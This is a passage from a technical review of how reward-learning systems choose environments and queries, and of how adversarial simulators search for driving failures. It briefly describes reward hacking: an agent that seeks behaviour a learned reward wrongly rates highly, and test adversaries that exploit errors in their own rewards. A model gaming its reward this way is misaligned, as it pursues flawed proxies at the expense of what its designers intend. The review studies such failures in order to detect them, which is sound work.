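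The researchers built four kinds of environment set. In one, all the environments were equivalent. In another, they were similar enough for a reward learned in one to work well in the rest. In a "uniformly diverse" set, every pair was meant to be about equally different. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some environments had much in common with the others and some had little. The learner asked for 100 demonstrations, one at a time, and the researchers repeated each test 20 times.

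With equivalent environments, every method did about equally well, including those that only imitate the expert. For the two diverse kinds of set, the researchers also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss across those environments, multiplied by 100, with standard errors of at most 0.22.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
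| Information rule, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information rule after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Regret rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, the information rule chose each environment about equally often, as a round-robin does, and its loss was only 9% lower than the round-robin's. The regret rule did slightly worse than the round-robin there, despite using far more computation.

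In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the information rule's loss on new environments was 36% lower than the round-robin's. The rule concentrated demonstrations on the environments that had the most in common with the rest and on the one that had the least. A round-robin gives that isolated environment only a tenth of the demonstrations, regardless of how much the learner still has to learn there. On the ten training environments, the round-robin's loss was about three times the information rule's.

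The warm-up is itself a round-robin, so its length sets the mix of the two methods. The loss on the training environments grew steadily as the warm-up got longer. Using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up raised the loss by about 15%, and using half raised it by up to 30%. Most of the increase came with warm-ups longer than that, which left too few demonstrations to make up for the earlier ones.

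The arbitrarily diverse sets were much more diverse than the uniformly diverse ones as well as less even, and the experiment can't fully separate these two explanations for the rule's advantage. Villin and colleagues measure each set's diversity by an angle that has to be above zero for two environments together to determine the reward up to a constant. They aimed for about 0.79 radians in the uniformly diverse sets but got an average of 0.03, against 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse ones.

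### A hundred mazes

Villin and colleagues then gave the learner 100 mazes on a grid of 49 squares. The agent earned a different reward for waiting on each of three goal squares. The mazes ranged from almost empty to heavily obstructed, and about a third had no route to any goal.

The information rule without a warm-up reduced the worst loss as much in 20 demonstrations as the round-robin did in 100. The round-robin's 100 demonstrations covered every maze exactly once, so it couldn't return to the useful ones. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The information rule also beat the round-robin and the regret rule when the set contained only 20 mazes or five. Informed choice therefore still beats random choice when the list is short, although a short list limits how many demonstrations the learner can waste.

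Much of this gain depended on reacting to the expert. The researchers also tested choosing all the environments in advance, without seeing any demonstrations. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the best version of this had a loss of 12.64, almost the same as the rule that reacted to each demonstration. But in the mazes, choosing in advance did worse than the round-robin, possibly because the goals are in unknown places and which maze is useful next depends on which goals the learner has already found.

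### What an unsolvable maze can teach

The information rule often chose unsolvable mazes. As described earlier, the expert's wandering in such mazes is evidence about the reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues overlook this evidence when they treat these mazes as uninformative. An example shows how strong it can be.

Suppose she starts on an open square in a sealed-off area. The learner assigns equal probability to the square being ordinary and to it being a goal, where waiting earns her reward. She can wait or move in one of four directions. If the square and everything else she can reach are ordinary, all five actions are equally good, and she takes each with probability 0.2. If the square is a goal, say she waits with probability 0.9 and makes each of the four moves with probability 0.025. Any given move is then eight times as likely if the square is ordinary, so if she moves away at the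 first step, the learner's probability that it is ordinary rises from 50% to 89%.

A demonstration in Villin and colleagues' mazes lasted 100 steps, long enough for the expert to give evidence of this kind about many squares. The learner needed this kind of evidence most, because its main task was to rule out ordinary squares. The reward had a separate weight for each of 245 combinations of square and action, and all but three were zero.

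An expert who always picks one best action, and stands still when nothing is worth doing, would teach the learner nothing in an unsolvable maze, because she would stand still on ordinary squares and goals alike. Villin and colleagues exclude such experts from their theory, because the learner identifies the reward from the expert's varied behaviour. Even when the expert varies her behaviour, the learner gains little from an unsolvable maze if the walls leave the expert only a square or two to move in, or if the aim is to locate the goals rather than rule out other squares.

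A real person who gives up would mislead the learner. If she waits for ten steps, the learner in the example multiplies the odds that she is standing on a goal by 0.9/0.2 at each step, reaching more than three million to one. All the experts in these mazes were programs that behaved as the learner assumed, so the tests do not show how often this would happen.

### Random environments and the questions asked in them

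CRED selects both an environment and a pair of trajectories to compare in it, so Tung and colleagues could test the two choices separately. They simulated ten users with different preferences in the moon-landing, tabletop and delivery tasks. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and the learned reward over a grid of feature values, where 1 is a perfect match.

CRED reached 0.998 in the moon landing, 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 in the delivery task. It passed 0.95 within four questions in the moon landing and ten on the tabletop, and the delivery task took about 16. A simpler method compared trajectories from a policy trained on the average reward in a fixed environment, and it levelled off at about 0.6. It stopped producing informative comparisons after about eight questions, because its questions could cover only features present in that environment.

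CRED's choice of environment and its choice of question both contributed to its performance, since removing either made it slower or less accurate in all three tasks. One reduced version kept the fixed environment but chose trajectories as CRED does. Another searched for environments but took its trajectories from the average-reward policy.

Tung and colleagues then replaced the search for environments with random sampling of as many environments as the search would have evaluated. They combined it with three ways of producing trajectories: CRED's own, the average-reward policy, and rollouts of random behaviour, from which the learner picked the most informative pair. Eight of the nine combinations of task and method did worse than CRED. The exception was random rollouts in the delivery task. These rollouts did not have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider range of street surfaces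 than sensible routes do, which supplied variety that would otherwise have had to come from the choice of environment.

This variety may make the questions harder to answer. In a study comparing CRED with random rollouts in random environments and with the average-reward policy, 25 people each answered six questions per method in the tabletop and delivery tasks. The researchers told participants to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. The table gives the median correlations between the learned rewards and weights the researchers had written to express these preferences.

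| Task | CRED | Random rollouts, random environments | Average-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant in three of these four comparisons, but not over random rollouts on the tabletop, despite the large gap between the medians. Both methods had a few outliers, and Tung and colleagues suggest these may be people who didn't follow the instructions. Participants also found CRED's questions easier, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 for ease of choosing, against 4.5 for random rollouts and 5 for the average-reward policy. They also reported the lowest mental workload with CRED.

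The study can't show how much of CRED's lead came from choosing environments, because the random method differed from it in both environments and trajectories. The closest comparison would have been CRED's trajectories in random environments, but the researchers limited the study to three methods to avoid tiring the participants. The reference weights are also more specific than the instructions. In the delivery task, for example, they penalise a metre of grass 20 times as heavily as a metre of paving, while participants heard only that grass might be less energy efficient. A participant who followed the instructions but cared little about grass would get a low score even if the learner had learned her preferences perfectly.

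### Rules that do worse than random

A selection rule can also do worse than random choice if it measures the wrong thing. Bajgar and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the expert's starting square in a gridworld. The starting square is part of the gridworld's set-up and affects what she can reveal.

In a gridworld with 36 squares and three kinds of terrain with unknown penalties, the rule that sought the expert's least predictable actions got stuck on the jail square. Another rule chose the square where the learner was least certain about the long-run value of each action. It beat random choice at first but then fell behind, because it kept returning to squares where more demonstrations could not reduce the uncertainty. Choosing by information gain left less uncertainty about the reward than either rule or random choice did, and the resulting policy earned more reward.

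The other gridworld had 49 squares, each with its own random reward. The rule based on long-run values had no advantage over random choice there, even at the start. The rule based on unpredictable actions was better than random for a while and then levelled off. Information gain again did best. The results are averages over ten sets of rewards in the first gridworld and 16 in the second, and the expert in both was a program.

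In the gridworld with the jail, a map of the information gain at one stage of learning shows that nearly all the gain was concentrated in a few starting squares. Random choice was wasteful because a random start usually gave the learner little new information.

### When random choice is enough

A simple calculation connects these results. Suppose the learner has one thing left to learn about the reward, and a fraction p of the environments would reveal it. The chance that n independent random draws all miss those environments is (1 − p)ⁿ. With five draws, this is 3% when p is 1/2, 59% when p is 1/10, and 95% when p is 1/100. A selection rule that can identify the useful environments needs to pick only one environment in each case.

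Random choice is enough when most environments would reveal what the learner still needs to know about the reward. This seems to be true of the simulated robots with altered gravity and bodies, and it is true of sets whose environments are equivalent or differ from one another to about the same degree. Random choice fails when only a few environments would reveal the missing information, as in the mazes where one particular wall has to send the expert to a new goal. It does even worse when several such pieces of information are missing, because the learner has to pick a useful environment by chance more than once.

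The choice also depends on how hard demonstrations are to obtain. The regret rule has to train many policies to choose environments, while random choice trains none. If a demonstration takes a person a minute, a learner in a task like Hopper would probably do better to spend that computing time collecting more demonstrations in random environments. If every demonstration needs a skilled operator, even a small improvement per demonstration may justify the computation. This trade-off matters less for Villin and colleagues' information rule, which takes little extra computation.

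A designer who doesn't know whether choosing environments will help can score a random sample of them once. If the scores are nearly equal, choosing gains little. If a few are much higher than the rest, random draws will mostly miss those environments. But the score doesn't rise when an environment would expose a feature missing from every candidate reward, so only a random draw or a person looking for problems is likely to find such an environment.

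## Do the chosen environments expose unsafe driving?

He and Dragan provide the most direct evidence on driving. They tested their information rule on the highway merge, first with a program in the designer's place and then with 14 roboticists. In an earlier paper, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues present a learner that makes up trajectories with a model of the world and asks a person to label them, so that the agent can learn about a danger without running into it.

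### The road, the car and the six features

The task is the three-lane merge from the earlier examples, with two other vehicles and two cones. There are about 274,000 development environments and 91,000 deployment environments. Each drive lasts ten time steps, and the car replans halfway through.

He and Dragan describe their set of environments as very coarse. For example, they did not remove scenes in which another vehicle runs into a cone. In the published abstract, they call this an autonomous driving task. The preprint's abstract more accurately calls it "simplified".

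The six features are functions of the car's state and controls. The speed feature is the negative squared difference between the car's speed and a goal speed, and the control feature is the negative squared size of the steering and acceleration. The lane feature is a bell curve that peaks at the centre of the target lane. The vehicle and cone features are upside-down bell curves centred on each object, so the penalty is largest at the object and fades with distance. The last feature is zero on the road and falls in proportion to the car's distance past the edge.

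The bell curve has a finite peak, so even a collision reduces the reward by only a limited amount. The car will crash if it would gain more than that from the speed or lane feature. Whether it crashes on a given road therefore depends on the weights the designer wrote.

### Nine rounds with a simulated designer

In the first experiment, He and Dragan fixed one set of true weights and had a program write the proxy rewards, following the exponential model of a designer. They compared choosing the next environment by largest information gain, by highest difficulty score, and at random. All three methods started from the same environment and ran for nine iterations. To measure progress, they drew 500 environments from the deployment set and used them to compute the relative regret of the average weights under the learner's belief. They did this in both the joint and the independent mode.

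The information rule led to lower regret than the difficulty score or random choice in both modes (p < 0.05). The average weights it produced also did better than the designer's proxy taken literally, so the learner benefited from the inference as well as from the choice of environments. The paper shows the size of these gains only in plots.

All the runs used the same true weights, so they show how the results vary with the starting environment but not how they would vary between designers who want different things.

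The number of runs is also unclear, because He and Dragan report six random initial environments in the main text and five random seeds in the appendix. With so few runs, the difference matters for their claim of significance. If the information rule beat another rule in every run, a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses, would give p = 0.031 with six runs but 0.063 with five. They do not name their test, and one that accounts for the size of the differences could reach significance with five runs.

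Relative regret does not show how serious a failure is. It divides the loss by the range of true reward available on that road, so the worst option scores 1 whether it is a late merge or a collision. The average could therefore fall because of many small improvements, with no fewer crashes. Rare failures may also not show up in the test. If a reward fails on one road in a thousand, a sample of 500 roads will include none of those roads about 61% of the time.

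The simulated designer was far less reliable than the learner assumed. The learner set her rationality factor β to 1, while her actual β was 0.1 divided by the number of environments, or 0.01 with ten of them. He and Dragan chose the low value because a designer who works with several environments soon writes weights close to the true ones, and they wanted her to keep making mistakes. The information rule performed best despite this mismatch.

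### Measuring whether an environment is an edge case

Lower regret after nine iterations shows that the chosen environments were useful, but not that the car drove badly in them. To test this, He and Dragan computed a ratio for each proposed environment M:

r(M) = E[ regret of w in M ] / E[ average regret of w over the deployment set ]

Here w is a reward drawn from the learner's belief, and both regrets use the true weights. A ratio of 1 means that rewards drawn from this belief lead to as much regret in M as on a typical deployment road, and a higher ratio means that they lead to more regret in M.

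In the four-environment example, suppose the average relative regret over the deployment set is 0.1. In environment C, passing is worth +1 or −1 depending on the closeness weight, and the learner gives each value a probability of 0.5. If passing is actually worth −1, half of the rewards drawn from the belief make the car pass, each with a relative regret of 1. The average relative regret in C is then 0.5, so the ratio is 5. In B, the dense scene with one feasible path, the ratio is 0. In D, if passing between the cones is actually acceptable, only 5% of the draws lead to the wrong choice, and the ratio is 0.5.

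Of the three rules, the information rule chose the environments with the highest ratios. This is partly expected, because the rule favours environments where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, and some of that behaviour must then differ from the behaviour under the true reward. But the result was not guaranteed, because information gain doesn't measure how much is at stake, and an environment like D can score well without being an edge case for most plausible rewards. The regret on the 500 deployment roads is the more independent test, since the rule doesn't use those roads.

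### A nearly empty road and a crowded one

The nearly empty road mentioned earlier, on which the car crashed, was one of the environments the information rule proposed. A difficulty score based on distance would rank such a road as easy. *Assistive Robust Reward Design* (Dragan and He, 2020), a set of workshop slides, shows two more scenes that their method proposed. The car brakes hard and stops in one and crashes in the other.

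The two-feature example from the start shows how a road with a medium gap can reveal more than a crowded one. Suppose that after a few rounds, the plausible weights on the car feature range from 2 to 8. On a crowded road, merging has a lane feature of 0.9 and a car feature of −0.9, while waiting has 0.4 and −0.1. The car waits for any weight above about 0.6, so it waits under every plausible weight. On a road with a medium gap, the car feature for merging is only −0.2, so the car merges if the weight is below 5 and waits if it is above. If the designer's current weight is on the wrong side of 5, she will see the car misbehave on this road but not on the crowded one.

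This fits the earlier finding that the difficulty score picked similar crowded scenes, which the car drove through without failing. The nine environments it picked all come from the top 0.003% of a ranking of 274,000. Once the designer has written a reward that works in the first of these scenes, the others give her little reason to change it.

The difficulty score did worse than the information rule, even though the choice of test roads should have given it an advantage. In the deployment set, the other vehicles start in a narrower band around the car, which makes scenes more crowded. He and Dragan call this set "more difficult by design" in their 2020 workshop paper. A designer who practises on crowded roads might be expected to do well there.

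### Fourteen roboticists

The second experiment used real designers, whose true reward nobody could write down. He and Dragan therefore could not compute regret, so they defined seven criteria that a program can check.

| Criterion | The car violates it when it |
|---|---|
| Overspeed | exceeds the maximum allowed speed |
| Underspeed | drops below a minimum speed, for example by backing up |
| Discomfort | steers or accelerates harder than a set limit |
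| Collision | comes within a minimum distance of another vehicle |
| Crash into an object | comes within a minimum distance of a cone |
| Off track | crosses the left or right fence |
| Wrong lane | drives onto the wrong lane while merging |

The program checks each criterion at every time step and adds up the violations over the drive, giving them all equal weight. A car that drives slightly too fast for all ten steps gets a count of 10, while one that touches another vehicle for a single step gets 1. The printed formula for the last criterion is also puzzling, because it flags a car close to the centre of the left lane, although the car's task is to reach the leftmost lane. If the program followed it literally, successful merges would raise the count, so the formula presumably refers to some other lane.

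The reward features do not include these criteria, and the learner never uses them. He and Dragan give two reasons. First, breaking a rule is sometimes right, as when a driver slams on the brakes at the sight of an accident, and such trade-offs are hard to specify in advance. Second, the criteria cover only some kinds of bad driving. Tailgating, for example, breaks none of them.

The experts had ten minutes to get to know the features. They then met over Zoom and wrote rewards for four iterations under each of the three selection rules, with three random seeds. The researchers varied the order of the rules to balance out effects of practice and fatigue.

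Rewards written with the information rule led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment set. The experts also watched the car drive under their own rewards in each newly proposed environment, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about its behaviour. By these ratings, the information rule was also better than the difficulty score at finding edge cases.

Some of the scenes with the highest edge-case ratings broke none of the seven criteria. In three of the examples that He and Dragan show, the car only narrowly avoids a collision. They use these scenes to argue against choosing environments by violation count. The scenes also show that the violation count and the experts' ratings measure different things, so a reward could do well on one and badly on the other. But He and Dragan selected these examples for their high ratings, so the examples do not show how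 often a bad drive meets all seven criteria.

### How much the expert study can support

It is unclear how many designs the study collected. He and Dragan report "a total of 36 individual reward designs", which is four iterations times three rules times three seeds. If each of the 14 experts completed every combination, they wrote 504 designs in all, and at five minutes per design each expert needed three hours. If 36 is the total for the whole study, the experts together completed nine sequences of four designs, three for each rule, so one unusual designer could decide the result.

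The paper gives no numbers or significance test in the text for its main result, the lower violation count. Its description of the ratings also contradicts itself. A lower score is said to mean better behaviour, but environments are rated as edge cases by the inverse of that score, which would make good behaviour look like an edge case. The text also doesn't give the wording of the statements the experts rated.

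All 14 experts came from the researchers' own institution, so they could have known about the method or wanted it to succeed. The paper doesn't mention hiding from them which rule had proposed a scene, though hiding it might not have helped much, since a run of similar crowded scenes is easy to recognise. As roboticists, the experts were probably also better than most people at turning a driving preference into six weights, but people who write rewards for robots are the method's intended users.

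The earlier version of the study differs in ways that give the finding some extra support.

| | Workshop paper (2020) | Conference paper (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the reward | 11 | 6 |
| Human designers | the two researchers | 14 roboticists |
| Knowledge of which rule chose the scene | hidden from the designers | not mentioned |
| Edge-case measure with human designers | violations in the proposed scene, relative to the average on deployment roads | ratings of behaviour |

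The information rule did better in both versions, which had different numbers of features and different designers. But the two studies are not independent, because the same two researchers built the simulator, the difficulty score and the violation criteria for both. In the workshop version, they also wrote the rewards. They blinded themselves to which rule had chosen each scene, but could probably have guessed, because they knew that the difficulty score favours crowded roads.

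### What the comparison leaves out

The deployment set lies inside the development set, so any road in the test could also have come up during design. The experiments therefore test whether a few well-chosen roads can stand in for hundreds of thousands of similar ones, but not whether the reward works in conditions that the development set lacks, such as rain or a junction. He and Dragan acknowledge that their method works best when the development set covers everything in the deployment set, and that otherwise the car may still fail unexpectedly.

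The difficulty score is a weak baseline because its ranking ignores what the designer writes. A designer using it in practice would probably skip the near-copies and move on to a different kind of crowded scene. The information rule beat this particular formula in the experiments, but a better one, perhaps based on the time until two vehicles would collide, might have performed better.

He and Dragan also did not test a rule that chooses environments by expected loss, although they cite the existing risk-aware rule for choosing where to ask for demonstrations. The edge-case ratio hints at how such a rule might do, because it shows that the information rule already finds environments with high regret, which a regret rule would look for directly. In Villin and colleagues' artificial worlds and mazes, the information rule beat the regret rule, but those experiments had no moving traffic and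 no rare, severe outcomes such as crashes.

The results also provide no evidence about road users who react, because the other vehicles in the simulator never brake or make room. A real merge often depends on whether the driver behind slows down, so weights that work in the simulator might be too timid or too aggressive on a road.

### Asking about trajectories that never happened

He and Dragan's learner needs a simulator that can produce any development environment, and a designer who can write a reward for each one the learner proposes. Reddy and colleagues assume neither. Their agent does not know the dynamics, the reward or which states are unsafe. A person can recognise good and unsafe states, but the agent should ask her sparingly. Their method is ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

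1. The agent takes random actions in the training environment. From the recordings, the learner builds a model of which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state.
2. The learner uses this model to make up trajectories, choosing those that score highest on a selection rule.
3. The person labels each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The learner trains four neural networks to predict the labels and averages their predictions.
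5. The learner makes up new trajectories and repeats the process until the person is satisfied with what the model has learned. The agent then plans with the learned reward.

The learned reward of a step is the average of three fixed numbers, weighted by the predicted probability of each label:

reward = P(good) · R_good + P(unsafe) · R_unsafe + P(neutral) · R_neutral

To make up a trajectory τ, the learner maximises

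J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the selection rule, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. With λ = 0, the learner may propose something physically impossible. With a very large λ, it proposes only trajectories that could really happen.

Reddy and colleagues generate one trajectory per round with each of four selection rules. The first maximises disagreement between the four networks, a rough measure of uncertainty. The second maximises the predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the networks wrongly rate highly. This is a check for reward hacking, because an agent that plans with the learned reward would seek out the same behaviour. The third minimises the predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states, and the fourth favours trajectories far from those already labelled.

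### Navigation around a trap

The navigation task takes place on a square map with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. During training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, where it rarely gets near the trap. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to go around the trap to reach the goal. A simulated person answers the learner's questions with the correct labels. Before the first question, the learner has a few demonstrations with no examples of the trap.

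Reddy and colleagues compared their method, ReQueST, with two learners that could ask only about trajectories they had carried out in the training environment. One learner followed the current reward model and the other moved at random. Neither completed the task from the new starting corner or learned to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap.

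The process also corrected an error before the agent acted on it. The demonstrations showed neutral states near the starting corner and good states farther up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going farther in the same direction would be even better, so the trajectories with the highest predicted reward ended in the upper right corner. The simulated person labelled them neutral. After a few more questions, the high-reward trajectories clustered inside the goal, the low-reward ones inside the trap, and those with uncertain rewards along the edges of both.

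This clearly shows that a learner can learn about unsafe states without visiting them, but the task made that easy. Each question was a single jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, with λ = 0, although the real agent could move only a hundredth of the map's width per step. The researchers also gave the learner the dynamics in advance. A learner that has to discover the dynamics by random exploration may visit unsafe states in the process. Reddy and colleagues point out that the learned model can be reused for many later tasks, so the exploration need not be repeated for each one, and that recordings of safe expert behaviour could replace random exploration.

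Much of ReQueST's gain in this task came from being able to ask about any point on the map. When the comparison learner could also do so, by drawing positions at random, ReQueST's remaining advantage was that it learned faster. The results also depended on starting the agent in a different corner at test time. When the researchers tested it from the corner where it had trained, ReQueST, which uses labels on invented behaviour, did about as well as the learners that used labels on real trajectories, or worse.

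### The car-racing game

The other sequential task was a video game in which a car drives round a track and the learner's input is a small image from above. A step is good if the car reaches a new patch of road, neutral if it has already been there, and unsafe if it leaves the road. ReQueST earned more true reward than both learners whose queries covered only real drives. Those two learners' drives were similar and rarely left the road, so their reward models could not reliably distinguish the three kinds of step.

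Choosing which trajectories to ask about mattered more in this task than in navigation. ReQueST clearly outperformed a learner that drew trajectories at random from the same model of the world. When Reddy and colleagues removed each selection rule in turn, performance fell most without the rule that minimises predicted reward, since leaving the road is rare unless the learner looks for it. In navigation, only removing the uncertainty rule hurt performance, so the best rule depended on what the training data lacked.

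The game is weak evidence about whether a learned reward carries over to new roads, because the cars started from the same range of situations in training and testing. The improvement came from better coverage of those situations. The trajectories also had to be constrained to be realistic, because the generated images otherwise became hard to interpret. Each trajectory therefore started from a real recorded state, and the model predicted what followed.

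Leaving the road also carries only a small penalty in this game, so a car that learns the reward does not learn to avoid danger in every case. The car gains 10 for a new patch of road and loses 1 for leaving the road, a ratio the researchers chose to keep it from being too cautious. A step with a 10% chance of reaching new road and a 90% chance of leaving the road still has an expected reward of 0.1, so the car would prefer it to a neutral step. In the navigation task, where the trap had a penalty of 10 and the goal a reward of 1, the same probabilities would give −8.9.

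Reddy and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds. Programs answered all the questions correctly, so the results do not show whether a person could reliably label a made-up drive.

### Real people and imagined clips

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent had only a first-person view of a simulated arena, where it had to collect three apples, including one behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge. In another, two blocks on the floor carried the reward signal, and the agent was supposed to leave them alone.

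Twenty contractors explored the arena for 160 hours in total, under instructions to avoid the unsafe areas. The learner trained its model of the world on these recordings and then generated short video clips. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the situation was at every moment. Drawing the curves took another ten hours.

In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained such a mistake and repeated the process, and the final agent was about as safe. This suggests that a learner can find out about dangerous states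 without visiting them, since the dynamics came from recordings and the labels from people. The evidence is stronger here than in the navigation task.

In the version with the blocks, the standard agent pushed them apart, which set its reward permanently high, and it collected almost no apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task.

The study provides less evidence about which clips to ask about. The contractors labelled 500 clips of random behaviour and then 200 that the learner had optimised for high or low predicted reward, but the researchers did not compare the optimised clips with 200 more random ones. They also did not test the agent in a different kind of environment from the one it trained in. Part of the reward was also hand-written. The agent received a large bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly fell, which happens when it eats an apple.

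Rahtz and colleagues discuss a limit of their method that would also matter for driving. The method works best when unsafe states have recognisable near misses that the model can learn from, such as standing close to an edge. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor has no such warning, because it goes from safe to unsafe the moment its grip opens. Driving has both kinds of danger. A car following too closely is visibly near an accident, but one entering a blind junction may look safe until the last moment.

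### Later driving work

A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of He and Dragan's experiments and no new driving test of rules for choosing environments in reward learning. Recent work on driving rewards addresses other problems. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), for example, uses vision-language models to write reward functions. It defines the best reward as the one whose trained policy earns the highest average score over a distribution of environments, where a separate fitness function scores each drive. This definition takes the distribution as given, and someone still has to supply the fitness function.

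## Could a rule checker or a search for crashes find the same failures?

The main alternative to questioning a designer is to write down what counts as failure. An engineer lists events that must not happen, such as a collision or leaving the road, and a program searches for environments in which the car causes one. The program needs no estimate of the true reward, and nobody has to answer questions while it searches.

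### Searching for rare failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find the failures of a fairly good car. If the car crashes once in 100,000 drives, an engineer needs about 10 million drives to see 100 crashes. Three methods from 2018, cited by He and Dragan, speed this up.

Koren and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to automated cars. This method treats disturbances in the simulator, such as a pedestrian stepping out, as the actions of a second agent. That agent receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely disturbances. It therefore searches for the most likely failure.

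O'Kelly and colleagues used rare-event simulation to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. The program samples dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each crash less weight to correct for this. If it samples the conditions that lead to crashes 1,000 times too often, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash, and 10,000 drives are enough to see 100 crashes that would take about 10 million drives to see in ordinary traffic.

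Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent will fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they also used failures from weaker versions of the agent saved earlier in training. The tester tries the conditions with the highest predicted risk first.

He and Dragan point out that such methods need someone to define hard constraints that the robot must not break. The search can only find failures that violate these constraints.

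### Keeping the crashes realistic

The search program also has a reward function and can exploit errors in it. If it earns points for any collision, it may learn to ram the tested car or to swerve in front of it when no driver could brake in time. We learn little about the tested car from such crashes, so recent tools add rules for which crashes count.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, train an adversary, a program that drives the other vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway. The adversary earns a little reward whenever it is closer to the tested car than a safe distance, and a bonus of 30 for a valid crash. It loses points for an invalid one. A crash is invalid if the adversary cut in or braked while closer than the safe distance, or accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane. For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is

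d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2a + 0.2 v_f + 5 metres

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars in metres per second, a is the braking rate of 5 m/s², and 0.2 seconds is the reaction time. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the tested car runs into an adversary that cut in 12 metres ahead and later braked, the crash can count, but it doesn't count if the adversary cut in 8 metres ahead.

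DYNASTO then varies the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates. It replays the adversary's recorded manoeuvres but lets the tested car respond to each new situation. Limited to 4,000 test runs, DYNASTO found 60–70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. It found roughly 200 distinct failures for each of two driving controllers. A clustering program grouped these into about 12 patterns. In one, the tested car failed to brake for a slowing vehicle, and in another it changed lanes into a vehicle beside it. Both controllers had only brief training, and every test involved just two vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator.

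*AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the road in front of the tested car into three regions. In the danger region, a crash is unavoidable even if the car brakes at once. In the boundary region, the car can avoid a crash by reacting promptly and braking hard. In the safety region, it has time to brake gently. The program controlling the other vehicle earns reward for the area it occupies in each region, with weights that encourage it to enter the boundary region. A crash counts as valid if the tested car runs into the other vehicle, and not the reverse. The table compares this reward with four other methods, each over 1,000 simulated scenes.

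| What guides the other vehicle | Collisions | Valid collisions | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthSim's three regions | 287 | 270 | 94% |
| Time until collision | 290 | 222 | 77% |
| Braking needed to avoid a crash | 290 | 205 | 71% |
| Time left to brake | 256 | 162 | 63% |
| Natural driving with more frequent attacks | 192 | 116 | 60% |

AuthSim caused about as many crashes as the best of the other methods, but far more of them were valid. A valid crash is not always avoidable, though. In AuthSim's lane-change crashes, the vehicles collided an average of 0.75 seconds after the other vehicle began to cut in. With the study's reaction time of 0.3 seconds and maximum braking of 4 m/s², the tested car could slow down by only 1.8 m/s in that time. The other vehicle cut in 7.2 metres ahead on average, closer than the 10 metres DYNASTO requires when both vehicles travel at 25 m/s. The two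 tools could therefore assign fault for the same crash differently.

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) looks for failures that take several vehicles to cause. It trains three surrounding cars to approach and encircle the tested car. When one gets close, it follows a scripted manoeuvre, such as moving into the tested car's lane and braking. The scripts are based on US government studies of how crashes begin. To keep the driving realistic, the surrounding cars must brake if they are about to hit something or leave the road.

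On four-lane roads, 9.3–14.9% of MARL-OT's runs ended in a safety violation, depending on the road layout. When the surrounding cars learned separately instead of cooperating, the rate was 4.7–11.0%. The largest gain was 136%, at a T-intersection, and there was no gain where lanes merged. Five experienced testers rated the realism of a sample of the violations, and the median was above 4 out of 5 for every road layout. The safeguards caused some of the least realistic scenes. In one, a surrounding car crawled along in front of the tested car because the braking rule was slowing it down.

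### Faults in the driving and faults in the reward

A crash is the fault of the policy if the car could have scored higher under its own reward function by driving differently, and the fault of the reward function if crashing earns the highest score available.

In the earlier example, either fault can make the car merge into the narrow gap, and the two merges would look the same on video. With a weight of 1 on the car feature, merging scores higher than waiting, so a car that merges is following its reward. With a weight of 4, waiting scores higher, so merging is a mistake under the car's own reward.

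*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward fault that arises in practice. When an obstacle blocks the road, a human driver would wait, but the trained car drives into it because the penalty for making no progress adds up until it exceeds the penalty for a collision. If the penalty is 0.1 per step for standing still and 5 for a collision, for example, crashing incurs a smaller total penalty whenever the wait would last more than 50 steps. Better training on this reward would make the car more likely to crash.

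Abouelazm and colleagues instead changed the reward, adding a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to other road users and removing the penalty for running out of time. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reduced collision rates by 21% on average compared with other rewards.

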